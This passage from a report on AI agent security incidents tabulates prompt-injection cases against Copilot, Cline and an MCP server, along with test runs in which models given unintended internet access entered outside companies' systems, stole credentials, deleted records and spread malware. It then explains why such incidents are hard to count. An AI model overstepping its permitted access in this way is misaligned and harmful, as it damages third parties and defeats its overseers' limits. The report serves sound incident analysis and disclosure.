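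The table compares the cases. For EchoLeak, Cline and Mittwald, the steps are the main stages in the public account. For Mythos 5 and the research model, they are the agent's actions. For the two Opus models, the table gives the number and length of the runs instead. A dash means the accounts named above give too little detail to count.

| Case | Entry point | Tools or systems involved | Steps | Harm | Test that would have exercised it |
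|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from an outsider | Copilot's search, link display, a trusted Microsoft service | 3 stages | Possible data theft; no known victims | Injection test on the full product, with network monitoring |
| Cline | Title of a bug report | Command line, shared cache, release job | 4 stages | Unauthorised software on users' machines for about 8 hours | Injection test in a copy of the real pipeline |
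| Mittwald | Flaw in an MCP server | Session tokens, hosting accounts | 2 stages | 56 customer projects compromised | Conventional security test of the server |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unintended internet access | Real company's website and database | Four runs of roughly 10–34 hours | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Long task with an unreachable target and a real-looking alternative |
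| Claude Mythos 5 | Unintended internet access | Email provider, PyPI, stolen credentials | 1,881 actions | 15 systems ran malware; one live database entered | Long task with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution |
| Anthropic's research model | Unintended internet access | Network scanning, cloud accounts | 1,329 actions | Unrelated systems entered, files downloaded | Long task whose target disappears |
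| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Unintended internet access | Third parties' systems | One run of roughly 10–34 hours | Third parties' systems entered | Impossible task, with and without a way to abort |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Unintended internet access | Another company's systems | – | One company's systems entered | Check of the test's isolation, then a long task with unclear scope |
| Google's Gemini | Unintended internet access | Guessed and publicly exposed passwords | – | Three companies' systems entered; reportedly no data taken | The same as for Meta |

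Checking the network connection before the tests began would have prevented the Anthropic incidents with much less effort than any test of the models' behaviour, but it would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered.

### Why incidents are hard to count

Companies can publish only the incidents they notice, and they don't have to publish all of those. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July, but the Google case became public only when The Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September. A company that searches its records and publishes the results can therefore look worse than one that does neither. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models.

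Reports of finding no incidents are rarer still. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, said an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Most incident reports also lack the totals needed to calculate a failure rate. Nobody has published how many hostile emails Copilot handled safely or how many companies run agents like Cline's without trouble. Anthropic comes closest, with a first review that found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the rate among runs where it actually did could be much higher. The review also missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481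 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further cases as severe.

Public databases don't solve the problem, partly because they mix researchers' findings with real attacks. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for three flaws that researchers found in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool for managing code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes what an attacker could have done with these flaws, which isn't evidence that anyone did. News headlines also blur this distinction. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) covers "four July attacks" that were all the work of research teams.

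The monitor also has two entries for the Meta incident. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the same event as harm to property. Adding up the entries would count one real break-in twice and a set of repaired flaws as a third incident.
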